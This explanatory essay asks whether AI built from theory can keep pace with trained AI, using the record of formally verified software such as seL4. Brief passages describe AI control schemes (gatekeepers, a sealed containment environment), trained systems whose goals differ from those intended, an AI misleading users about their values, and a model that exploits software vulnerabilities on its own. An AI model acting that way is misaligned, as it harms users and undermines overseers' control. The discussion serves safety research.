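# Can AI built from theory keep pace with AI that is trained first and studied afterward? The evidence from formally verified software

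## Two ways to build AI, and what it means to prove software correct

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their designers and users intend. Some alignment researchers believe nobody should build a very powerful system until its designers can explain why it will behave well. Developers of today's leading AI instead train a system on large amounts of data, then test and study it to find out what they have made. Software engineers have faced a similar choice for about half a century. They can prove mathematically that a program does what it should, or they can write it, test it and patch it when it fails. Comparing the records of proved and tested software therefore provides some evidence on whether AI built from theory could keep up with AI built by training.

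Speed matters because developers compete. Suppose a careful developer needs ten years to build, with guarantees, what its rivals can train in one. The rivals' systems will then be in use for nine years before the safe one exists. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a version of this argument in its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If one developer paused to add safety measures while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic has an interest in this argument, which is its stated reason for dropping an earlier promise to bring its own models' risk down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It also concedes that the situation has not yet arisen, but the logic holds for any safety method that is slow enough.

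*Understand-before-build* development means building a system only after a theory explains why it will have the required properties. *Train-first* development means training a system on data or feedback, then learning about its behaviour through testing and study. Real projects can fall between the two. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) describes one such arrangement, in which a trained language model writes a program together with a mathematical proof that the program meets its stated requirements. A small checking program rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. The model's makers may have little idea how it works, but the program it delivers has been proved to meet those requirements before anyone runs it.

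### The alignment tax

What developers give up by using the safer method is usually called the *alignment tax*. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference page on a forum where much of the alignment debate takes place, defines it as the extra cost of making sure a system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned alternative. This can include developers' time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to a maximum where alignment makes the system useless.

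Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates a performance tax, a development tax (researchers' effort, computing, payments for human feedback) and a time-to-deployment tax. The performance tax is T percent if an aligned model needs T percent more computing at the time of use to match the unaligned model on some task. For example, the tax is 100 percent if the aligned model must always produce two answers and keep the better one. Leike argues that even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch suppliers easily. The tax can also be negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback, to untuned models of similar size.

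Delay is probably the main concern for understand-before-build development. A method can do well on performance and cost but still arrive too late, in which case it is not "date-competitive", a term from AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness*. *Keeping pace* therefore means reaching comparable capability at a delay and cost that developers and users will accept. Nobody has a good measure of how much delay they will accept. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), and its shares jumped on the news (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This shows that a leading developer can tolerate a delay of weeks, at least once, but it is very little evidence about delays of years.

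According to LessWrong, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees two ways of dealing with the tax. Developers and governments can accept it, or researchers can find ways to reduce it. The history of verified software is relevant to both, because users had to decide whether proofs were worth the cost and researchers spent decades trying to lower it.

### How a neural network comes to exist

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, contrasts ordinary programs with the AI systems his company makes. An ordinary program does something because a person wrote the instruction for it. For example, a character in a video game speaks a line because a programmer put it there.

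Those systems are neural networks. A network consists of layers of simple processing units, loosely modelled on brain cells, joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights or parameters. Large models have billions of them. At the start of training the weights are more or less random and the output is nonsense. The training algorithm shows the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would have reduced the error, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this for each example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 experts, describes training on billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model by rewarding or penalising its answers, typically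 alternating this with tests until the results are good enough.

As Amodei points out, people choose the network's basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. But nobody decides what a particular weight is for, and no design document explains it. The network's patterns for recognising a face or continuing a sentence come out of the adjustments made during training. Amodei quotes a co-founder, Chris Olah, who likes to say that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Researchers try to understand the network afterward because it isn't finished until training ends.

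*Interpretability* is the study of a trained network's internal workings, with the aim of explaining or predicting its behaviour. Researchers disagree about how far it has got. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team, which long aimed to explain its models' mechanisms fully, has turned toward safety work that could prove useful within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar turn, and Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nick Cammarata, however, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field has been too pessimistic. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata's preliminary audits of the newer Qwen3-32B suggest that around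 90 percent of its neurons have one main function and only 2 to 4 percent remain obscure.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, it would still be knowledge about an already trained network, and knowing what each neuron responds to is not nearly enough to predict what the whole network will do in a situation nobody has tried.

### The parts of a proof

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program or design meets a written specification in every case the proof covers. A much-cited example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware and that all other software depends on). Gerwin Klein and colleagues describe its verification in *seL4*.

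The *specification* is the precise statement of what a system must or must not do. It can leave many details open. For example, a kernel's scheduler decides which task gets the processor next. The top-level specification of seL4 allows the scheduler to pick any task that is ready to run, or to idle. A second, more detailed specification requires it to search the queues in order of priority and let tasks of equal priority take turns. The program itself, written in C, is the level below that.

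Klein and colleagues connected these levels with a technique called refinement. Roughly, they defined a relation *R* that links each state *s* of the program to the corresponding states *σ* of the specification. They then showed that whenever *R* links *s* to *σ* and the program can move from *s* to *s′*, the specification allows a move from *σ* to some *σ′* that *R* links to *s′*. If this holds for every kind of step, it holds for a run of any length, because *R* still links the two states after each step, so the argument applies again. The team proved that the C code refines the detailed specification and that the detailed specification refines the top-level one, so the C code refines the top-level one too. They modelled user programs as able to change any memory open to them in any way, so the result covers hostile software as well as buggy software.

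People write such proofs in a *proof assistant*, a program such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean that checks every step mechanically. Although finding the proof takes ingenuity, the component that checks it can be very small. Klein and colleagues suggest that anyone who distrusted Isabelle's checker could write an independent one in a few hundred lines.

A proof still depends on its *trusted computing base*, which is everything it assumes to be correct without proving it. (Security engineers also use the term for the parts of a system that can bypass its security.) In the original seL4 proof, this included the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, along with the hardware, some hand-written assembly code and the code that starts the kernel. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) describes a later proof that the translated machine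 code does what the C code means, so users no longer had to trust the compiler.

The seL4 designers wrote a series of prototypes, the proof team loaded them into Isabelle, and the two groups revised both together until design and mathematics matched. "Before" in understand-before-build has to mean before anyone relies on the system, because almost nothing would qualify if the theory had to be finished before construction began.

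### A short program that passes its tests

Klein and colleagues give a fragment of C small enough to check by hand. All three variables are whole numbers:

`if (x < y) z = x/y else z = y/x`

A tester might try it with the first two pairs of inputs below. Together they exercise every line and both branches, which testers call full coverage. The code handles both pairs correctly but fails on the other two.

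| x | y | Is x < y? | What runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | no | z = y/x | 2/4, rounded to 0 |
| 8 | 16 | yes | z = x/y | 8/16, rounded to 0 |
| 0 | −1 | no | z = y/x | −1/0, division by zero |
| −1 | 0 | yes | z = x/y | −1/0, division by zero |

To prove that the fragment never divides by zero, we must show that the divisor is non-zero in both branches. At `z = x/y` we know only that x is less than y, so we can't rule out y = 0, which is possible whenever x is negative. In the other branch we know that x is greater than or equal to y and need x to be non-zero, but x can be 0 when y is zero or negative. The proof fails at both divisions, and the conditions under which it fails describe all the inputs that cause a division by zero.

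A thorough attempt would also turn up a division that overflows, which the published example omits. On most machines, a C whole number of this type ranges from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Dividing the lowest value by −1 gives an answer that is one too large to fit. The C standard leaves the result undefined, so proofs about C code have to rule out such cases too.

A good tester would think to try zero, as Klein and colleagues admit, and might well think to try the lowest number. But it is hard to know when to stop testing. Even this fragment has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years.

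The example also shows how much depends on the specification. For positive inputs, the program returns 0 unless x and y are equal, because whole-number division discards the fraction. If its author wanted the ratio of the smaller number to the larger, the program is useless. But with checks added for the bad inputs, we could still prove that it never divides by zero.

### What each kind of check rules out

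A passing test rules out failure on one input, under the conditions of that run. This is a weak guarantee, but it covers the real system, including the compiler and hardware that a proof may assume to be correct.

*Type checking* happens before the program runs. Each variable has a label (whole number, text, memory address), and the checker rejects code that mixes them in forbidden ways. If a language enforces its types strictly, this rules out entire classes of mistakes on every possible run, such as treating an arbitrary number as a memory address. It would not catch the error in the division fragment, because zero is a whole number. Some languages allow a type for "whole number other than zero", which would let the checker reject the fragment, and checking types this detailed is close to proof.

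In *model checking*, a program explores every state that a simplified model of a design can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. For example, if two machines share a lock, a model checker can try every order in which their messages might arrive and either confirm that they never both hold the lock or print the sequence of events that leads to it. Testers can easily miss such bugs because they may depend on rare timing. However, the number of states grows very fast as a design gets larger, so ten components with ten states each give ten billion combinations. The result also applies only to the model, and programmers can still make mistakes when they turn a sound design into code.

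A full proof of a program covers the code itself, for all inputs and for runs of any length, and it isn't limited to one rule or a manageable number of states. If the proof's assumptions hold, the seL4 kernel will never write past the end of a memory buffer or fail to return from a call. Klein and colleagues do not call the kernel secure for all purposes, partly because information might leak through channels that their specification is not detailed enough to represent.

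The kernel's developers still test it, too. According to the seL4 project's page on its proofs, they test the machine interfaces whose correctness the proof assumes and the versions of the kernel that no proof covers. They also test the verified code to check whether the specification describes what they expected.

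## AI safety proposals that require theory first

The seL4 team knew what an operating-system kernel was before they proved anything about one. Researchers who want theory first in AI disagree about how much of the equivalent knowledge is missing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, thought that nobody understood reasoning well enough to direct a powerful system toward a goal. Other researchers would use a system that nobody understands if someone could prove that its outputs were safe.

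### MIRI: a theory of reasoning

MIRI published its first research agenda in 2014. It called the central part "highly reliable agent design", which meant describing the basic parts of reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. Logical uncertainty is a typical topic. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs. A real system may have the rules of arithmetic and still not have worked out the trillionth digit of pi, because doing so takes too much computation. MIRI wanted a principled account of what probabilities such a system should assign to facts it has not worked out. It also wanted to know how a system should reason about a world that contains it, how it should decide when others can predict its decisions, and how it could trust a more powerful successor without simulating it.

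The end product would be a full description of an ideal reasoner, leaving efficiency aside. The closest existing description is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and could not run on any real computer.

Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, assessed this research in 2017. Dewey and colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for it and ended up with a simple one: past some level of capability, people may be unable to intervene in an AI system, so even small design mistakes could be catastrophic. Designers will make many mistakes if they lack a satisfying description of how the system should reason, so they need that description first. The argument relies on basic understanding being the best protection against problems nobody has thought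 of, rather than on any particular failure.

Dewey agreed with much of this but doubted that MIRI's research would supply the understanding. Dewey could find no case where a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers said that AIXI inspired their work, but MIRI needed such descriptions to provide much more than inspiration. They might take too much computation to approximate in practice, or might use the wrong concepts. For example, we could perhaps describe a neural network as a rough approximation of ideal induction and still learn nothing about how it fails.

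The work also had few advocates. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review MIRI papers, and afterward thought other technical research had more potential to reduce the risks. Dewey took seriously the possibility that academics were missing something, since philosophers had mostly ignored MIRI's decision theory, which Dewey thought was good. But a few philosophers had studied the decision theory closely and vouched for it, while nobody comparable had done so for highly reliable agent design.

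Dewey estimated about a 20 percent chance that MIRI's research would significantly help people build aligned AI if it matured and the field did little else. Allowing for other research lowered the estimate to about 10 percent. Dewey also saw a roughly 75 percent chance that the main alternative, training systems directly to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, was more promising. These are one person's guesses, and Dewey expected parts of the assessment to turn out wrong. But much of Dewey's remaining hope for MIRI's approach came from the chance that advanced AI would look very different from the machine learning of 2017, and that hope has weakened because today's leading systems are still trained neural networks.

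MIRI argued in 2017 that most approaches to very capable AI would require "long, multi-year delays" to align after the fact. If so, starting with an approach that people can understand might be quicker overall, even if it looks slower at first.

MIRI also announced a new research programme in 2017, and its executive director, Nate Soares, explained the reasoning behind it in a 2018 post. Soares called the aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". One of his examples is infinity, which could confuse the best mathematicians of 1700 if they asked what happens when you subtract it from both sides of "eight plus infinity equals infinity". Later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts, which students now learn.

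Soares suspected that ideas like "optimisation", and "aiming" a system at a goal, were similarly confused. Evolution shows why this could matter. It selected human genomes for reproduction, without any model of what it was doing, and produced minds whose goals only tended to go along with reproduction, so people now use birth control. Training a network might likewise produce a very capable system whose goals differ from those its developers trained it for.

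MIRI therefore looked for new foundations for optimisation that would be as widely applicable as deep learning's weight-adjusting methods but transparent from the start. Soares wrote that MIRI wasn't trying to beat machine learning on computational efficiency, speed of development or ease of deployment, and that its algorithms would not soon be used for tasks such as sorting cat pictures. The programme could therefore have met its own goals without keeping pace with machine learning.

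By then MIRI had produced some theoretical results, including logical induction (a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before proving them), new decision theories, and early statements of problems such as corrigibility (getting an AI system to accept correction). But MIRI kept the details of the new programme private by default, which made it hard for outsiders to judge.

A few years later, Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky felt that their alignment research had failed. A colleague explained their view publicly but noted that neither had checked the explanation. The research had produced results and some of it was continuing, but progress was too slow given how soon they expected very powerful AI. MIRI has since called for a halt to the development of such systems. This is probably the most direct evidence we have on whether theory can keep pace, because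 people who badly wanted it to succeed concluded that it hadn't. But it comes from one small organisation working on a very ambitious version of the problem.

Others continued with related work, often called *agent foundations*. Vanessa Kosoy is trying to develop a mathematical theory of learning agents that would support proofs about alignment. In one of Kosoy's proposals, an AI system works out which programs the physical world was running before anyone switched the system on, picks out those that behave like agents, and infers what they want. The system would gain nothing by manipulating people afterward, since that can't change which programs were already running. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded Kosoy's research, but by September 2026 ARIA's *Funded projects* listed the grant as closed. Several other theory grants had closed too, so the closure is weak evidence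 about the health of the field.

### Provably safe systems: run only code that carries a proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) calls for much less insight into intelligence and much more proof. An AI system that nobody has to trust would write both a program and its proof, but not the checker, as in the arrangement Kleppmann describes. Such a program is an example of *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s for fairly modest properties such as type safety.

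The paper predicted that AI would get much better at finding proofs, partly because it can break a large problem into smaller ones. Suppose a proof is 40 symbols long and each symbol can take two values. A blind search has 2⁴⁰ candidates to try, or about a trillion. If the AI can guess the halfway point, it can search for the two halves separately, which takes 2²⁰ + 2²⁰ attempts, or about two million. Most of the difficulty is then in guessing good halfway points.

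Tegmark and Omohundro think powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of networks look too messy to verify. They concede that this is controversial. Developers would train networks to discover useful algorithms, then have AI rewrite those algorithms as ordinary code with proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro expect little or no loss of performance, because they think networks are powerful mainly because they are easy to train. Once training has found a good algorithm, they argue, other software should be able to run it just as well. They may be right, but they don't demonstrate this for a large language model. They also worry that a system might need roughly human-level intelligence to turn its own know-how into code, in which case the method would start working only after the dangerous system existed. They therefore suggest having a different AI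 study the network from outside.

Proofs would not help much if people could still run unproved software. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want a global standard for hardware that runs code only if it comes with a suitable proof. Their example is a terrorist group that wants to design and release a virus. Under their scheme, the design software would reject unsafe designs, the chips would reject uncertified software, and the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety. Verified systems would not have to outcompete unverified ones, because the unverified ones wouldn't run. But the scheme needs every maker of powerful hardware to comply. Tegmark and Omohundro think it would be worth a lot of money, and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, at a time when the world economy produced about $105 trillion a year.

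They also argue that no other path is safe. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a clever enough adversary may find it. This seems right for a finite system that we have modelled exactly. But a proof can exist and be far too long for anyone to find, so failing to prove a system safe doesn't show that it is unsafe.

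The paper is a manifesto with a list of research problems. Most of those problems, such as developing a rigorous framework for provably compliant hardware, would have to be solved before anyone could build what the paper describes.

### Guaranteed safe AI: check what the system would do

Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote a broader proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which describes a family of methods with three components. For a household robot that must not hurt anyone, the *world model* would be a mathematical description of what happens if the robot moves its arm in a certain way. The *safety specification* would define which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* would use the world model to produce either a proof that the robot meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

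Without a world model, we can only prove things about the robot's outputs, such as that it never applies more than a certain force, not about what that force does to a person. The model can list a range of possible human actions and require the verifier to check them all, so it doesn't have to predict exactly what a person will do.

The guarantee is only as good as the model, and the paper gives a simple formula for this. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system behaves safely for *n* steps according to the model. Then the system should behave safely in reality for those steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, a thousand steps are safe with probability at least 99.9 percent. If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee drops to about 37 percent, even though the proof is correct.

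Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives a few of the levels.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; assumptions are implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect, fully audited by human experts | 5: none needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
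| Specification (0–7) | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: an automated tool that keeps adapting its tests to make the system fail | 10: a sound bound on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above on its scale. A level 8 verifier can stop after a finite time and report how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered. No amount of ordinary testing reaches this level.

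To argue for theory, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. This supports their view that theory makes things safer, but it is weaker support for requiring theory first, because people built the bridges before they had the theory.

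The architecture works with any kind of AI inside it, including a trained network that nobody understands. This is the main reason to think it could keep pace, because developers could still use the most capable systems and would need theory only for the checks around them. The authors say the approach could plausibly stay competitive, but they haven't measured what it costs.

The amount of theory needed also varies a lot between uses. One proposed AI system would translate programs from C into Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. The specification is that the new program does the same thing as the old one and lacks certain security flaws. The world model only has to cover which inputs are allowed and what an attacker can do. Guaranteeing that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a definition of harm and a detailed model of what people do with advice. Researchers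 dispute whether anyone could write such a model.

### What became of Safeguarded AI

Dalrymple, usually known as davidad, tried a version of this with public money. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has been running since mid-2024 with a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific models and proofs to control the risks from other AI agents. It was meant to provide guarantees like those we expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. ARIA also hoped a successful demonstration would help persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

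In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. It no longer seemed worthwhile to him to pay a special team to develop AI skills that ordinary models would probably soon have, and he would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work into mathematical tools.

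ARIA then dropped a planned round of funding for AI in physical systems. It had wanted to show that a guarded way of deploying AI could be much safer than a general-purpose chat service. That demonstration made most sense if developers might keep high-risk AI off the open market, but they had not done so. Dalrymple became an adviser and Nora Ammann took over as director. Ammann set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, conceding that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, and will finish at the end of 2027. Dalrymple's favourite idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

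Dalrymple described the programme's progress in July 2026, on Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. He compared unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers can use inside a containment vessel. The AI works in a sealed environment and produces software, perhaps containing small single-purpose networks, along with a proof about it. Only the software leaves the environment, and only after the proof has passed. By then the programme had produced mostly theory and early tools, including a proof database called Kolm. Usable tools are expected by the end of 2027, according to the show notes.

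Rapid AI progress undermined the hope that everyone would wait for guarantees, but it also gave the programme much better AI for writing the proofs.

Dalrymple, a leading advocate of proofs, has also become much less worried about AI without guarantees. In January 2026 he told Vals, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, that models trained on human writing probably already have good enough values for further reflection and improvement to lead to a good outcome. He put the remaining risk at 5 to 8 percent, which he still considered unacceptable, and by July his estimate was below 5 percent. His confidence comes largely from his own conversations with models, and he admits he can't pass this evidence on to anyone else.

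### Christiano's recipe: let others build it, then make it safe

Paul Christiano proposed something quite different in an online exchange with Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk. Christiano wanted to find a way to align whatever AI research was already producing. A research programme might search for better networks and training algorithms and run them on ever more hardware. Christiano wanted a general recipe for using those networks, algorithms and hardware to make a benign AI that can compete with whatever the programme would otherwise have built. "Benign" here means only that the AI isn't actively trying to bring about something bad.

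Ideally, the extra effort would be *sublinear* in the effort spent on the original research, meaning it would grow less than proportionally. The table compares a safety method that always takes 10 percent of the original effort with one that takes the square root of the original effort, an example of sublinear growth. Effort is measured in person-years.

| Original research | Extra effort at a fixed 10 percent | Extra effort at the square root | Square root as a share of the original |
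|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Christiano initially suggested a constant amount of extra work, which would be 10 person-years in every row, but withdrew this as too strong. Extra work that grows sublinearly becomes a smaller share of the total as projects get bigger, but it can still be large. If it were 100 times the square root of the project's size in person-years, it would double the effort needed for the 10,000 person-year project and add 10 percent to the largest one.

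Dai thought it obvious that no recipe could work for every possible AI. Christiano agreed that some research programmes were probably hopeless, but expected that for each programme we would find either a recipe or a convincing argument that none exists. Such an argument would be useful too, because it could persuade people to treat that programme with care. Dai didn't see why we should expect to find one or the other. Dai also expected that if we did show that one design can't be aligned, the people who need convincing would assume that a different design could be both aligned and competitive.

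Dai also asked what happens when developers combine techniques. Even if we have a recipe for technique A and another for technique B, someone might use both techniques to build an unaligned AI that neither recipe can match. We might then have to treat the whole world as one big research programme to say anything meaningful. This is a serious difficulty for the proposal, since developers combine techniques all the time. Christiano hoped to handle A, then B, then the combinations that people seemed likely to use, and thought that solving A and B separately would often be most of the work. He accepted that some combinations would create new problems and that the plan had little chance without new abstractions.

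Dai also worried that an AI might lead its users to false philosophical conclusions, including about their own values. Dai didn't think such an AI could count as benign, and didn't see how anyone could show that a given system would avoid this. Under Christiano's narrower definition, a window is benign even though it won't protect you from seeing something that drives you mad. A benign AI could likewise cause a disaster through incompetence.

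Christiano thought the project might fail because some useful algorithms might be impossible to align while keeping them competitive. These algorithms build a model of a person and search for outputs that the model rates highly, for example to find the best translation of a sentence. If they can't be aligned this way, the most ambitious version of the goal is impossible. Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, which looks for formal explanations of what trained networks do.

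### How much theory each proposal needs

The proposals below are in order of how much theory must exist before anyone builds the system, from most to least. The history of verified software is much more relevant to some than to others.

1. **MIRI's programme** needs a theory of reasoning and optimisation before anyone builds a powerful system. Verified software offers little guidance on this, because its engineers already had a mature theory of what programs are.
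2. **Provably safe systems** can do without a theory of intelligence, but need specifications and proofs for all powerful deployed software and the hardware it runs on. The record is highly relevant, since these AI systems would be verified software.
3. **Guaranteed safe AI** needs a specification and a world model for each use, while the AI inside can remain a mystery. The record covers specifications and verifiers well, but verified programs have rarely needed a model of how people behave.
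4. **Safeguarded AI**, as revised in 2026, begins with specifications for security-critical software. The record applies almost unchanged, except that AI now does much of the work.
5. **Christiano's recipe** needs no theory before the original research starts, although someone must find the recipe by the time that research pays off. It doesn't have to involve proofs. If it does, the way their cost grows becomes crucial, and Ammann notes that the effort of proving software correct has historically scaled poorly with its size.

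## The argument from verified software, premise by premise

People have been able to prove programs correct for decades, but most programmers still don't. Someone who doubts that AI built from theory can keep pace could use this fact to make an argument with five premises. The table lists each premise and evidence that would refute it.

| Premise | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| 1. AI built from theory resembles verified software in the respects that decide speed and cost. | A field that resembles it more closely, where people do the theory first without falling behind |
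| 2. Verified software has stayed a small share of all software, although its benefits were known. | Proofs for most important software, or signs that few people knew what proofs offered |
| 3. The causes were cost, poor scaling and the difficulty of specification, not ignorance or fashion. | Teams that refused proofs even when they were cheap, or took them up after training with no fall in cost |
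| 4. These causes are at least as strong for AI. | Affordable proofs for large AI systems, with specifications that cover the harms people care about |
| 5. Competition gives developers no extra time. | Laws, customers or agreements that make developers wait years for a safer system |

If all five premises are true, AI built from theory probably won't keep pace with train-first AI. But someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together only about a 33 percent chance. The conclusion could still be right for other reasons.

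### Three ways to keep pace

"Keeping pace" could refer to the date of the first capable system, the cost per unit of capability, or the share of systems in use. The argument can hold for one of these measures and fail for another.

How much a delay matters depends on how AI develops. AI Impacts describes a scenario in which one AI system suddenly improves so fast that whoever owns it gains control of the future. In that scenario, a rival that is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer to build. In another scenario, AI comes to dominate the economy over several decades. Systems then win on cost and performance, and a delay of a few years hardly matters.

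A system can also be late without being expensive to use. If a proof adds $10 million to the cost of developing a program, that is $10,000 per user with 1,000 users, but one cent per user with a billion. The cost per user rises if the developers keep changing the program and have to redo the proof.

Even a system that is ready and affordable may not reach everyone. TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Researchers analysed drafts of version 1.3 mathematically before its release in 2018, and browsers and websites have widely adopted it. But *TLS-LTS* (Gutmann, 2026), which proposes an alternative for long-lived equipment, puts adoption of version 1.3 in embedded control systems at "essentially zero". Some of those systems are still moving from version 1.0 to 1.2.

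The argument is probably strongest on date, because a proof adds work before release whatever it saves later.

### Proofs that nobody would read

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) gave an early and influential version of the argument in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They expected program proofs to fail mainly because nobody would believe them. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem as they explain its proof to colleagues, referees read it, and other people simplify it and use the result elsewhere. This process exposes errors, though sometimes slowly. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before anyone found its fatal flaw. De Millo and his colleagues argued that a program proof would get no such scrutiny, because it consists of many pages of tedious steps without an interesting idea.

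Two of their other objections are closer to premise 3. First, proofs of small algorithms don't add up to a proof of a large system. They cited an estimate that more than half the code in real systems is user interfaces and error messages, and they saw no reason to think a proof would survive a change to a single line. Second, someone has to turn informal wishes into a formal specification, and no proof can check that step. The specification can be complicated, as with the French national railway's payroll, which involved more than 3,000 pay rates, and in real systems it changes daily or even hourly.

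De Millo and colleagues predicted that an automatic verifier, if anyone built one, would never report success on a real program. seL4 shows that machine-checked proofs of real programs are possible, although people had to write its proof. The argument about belief has also held up poorly, because proof assistants now check the tedious steps and people only need to examine the specification, the assumptions and a small checker.

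The points about specification have held up better. A proof is less informative if engineers keep adjusting the program and the specification to fit each other, as the seL4 team did. But anyone could have written the rule "never write past the end of a buffer" before seeing the code, so a proof of that rule is informative however often the team revised everything else.

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who replied to the paper at the time, comments on the dispute in his notes to *Letter to the Editor*. He thought the paper made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions. In his view, it offered a choice between sensible engineering with no verification and an unrealistic kind of verification that only the field's most naive supporters defended.

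### Why tested software worked so well

Tony Hoare published a logic for proving programs correct in 1969. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), he reported that software errors explained only about ten of the several thousand deaths that researchers had reliably attributed to dependence on computers. Telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines of code, with thousands of updates a year. Hoare credited this reliability to strict design reviews, testing, the correction of errors in products already in use, and over-engineering. As an example of over-engineering, engineers added programs that looked for suspicious data and reset it to safe values, which could lengthen the average time between crashes from hours to months.

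Hoare compares bugs to two kinds of mosquito: a vicious kind that bites immediately, so programmers find it and swat it, and a gentle kind that hardly ever bites. If each remaining error would show up once in 5,000 years, and users report 100 new ones a year, the program must contain about 500,000 errors. Fixing every reported error for a thousand years would remove only a fifth of them. Users can live with the rest because they use programs so predictably that they rarely run into them.

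This is a problem for premise 3. It suggests that verified software stayed rare partly because testing was good enough, so few people wanted anything better. The record would then be weaker evidence about AI, where a rare failure could be far worse than a crashed telephone exchange. Hoare also notes that many or most practitioners had not studied formal methods, or even computer science, at university, so ignorance probably helped keep verified software rare too.

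Theory also helped software that was never proved correct. Hoare traces several everyday practices to theory, including strict type checking and structured programming (writing programs without arbitrary jumps). Managers at IBM adopted structured programming after a theorem showed that any task could be programmed this way. However, the research behind the best practice of 1996 was more than twenty years old. Hoare considered this gap healthy, but a similar delay would almost certainly be too long for a theory of safe AI.

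### Stronger attackers and better tools

Steve Omohundro, Tegmark's co-author on provably safe systems, has replied to this kind of argument in online discussions. He accepts that the limited use of formal methods is some evidence of serious difficulties. But he considers the past a poor guide, because he expects much more powerful AI attackers to make proofs necessary and AI that is good at mathematics to make them easy to produce.

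The part about attackers fits Hoare's account well, because attackers look for the errors that ordinary users never encounter. Hoare (2009), in *Retrospective*, recalls a general belief that fatal accidents would eventually persuade software managers to consider proofs, but this never happened. When a bug destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the natural response was more testing. Instead, hackers got the industry interested in proofs by exploiting flaws that no reasonable testing strategy could remove. Attackers have since gained much better tools. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own.

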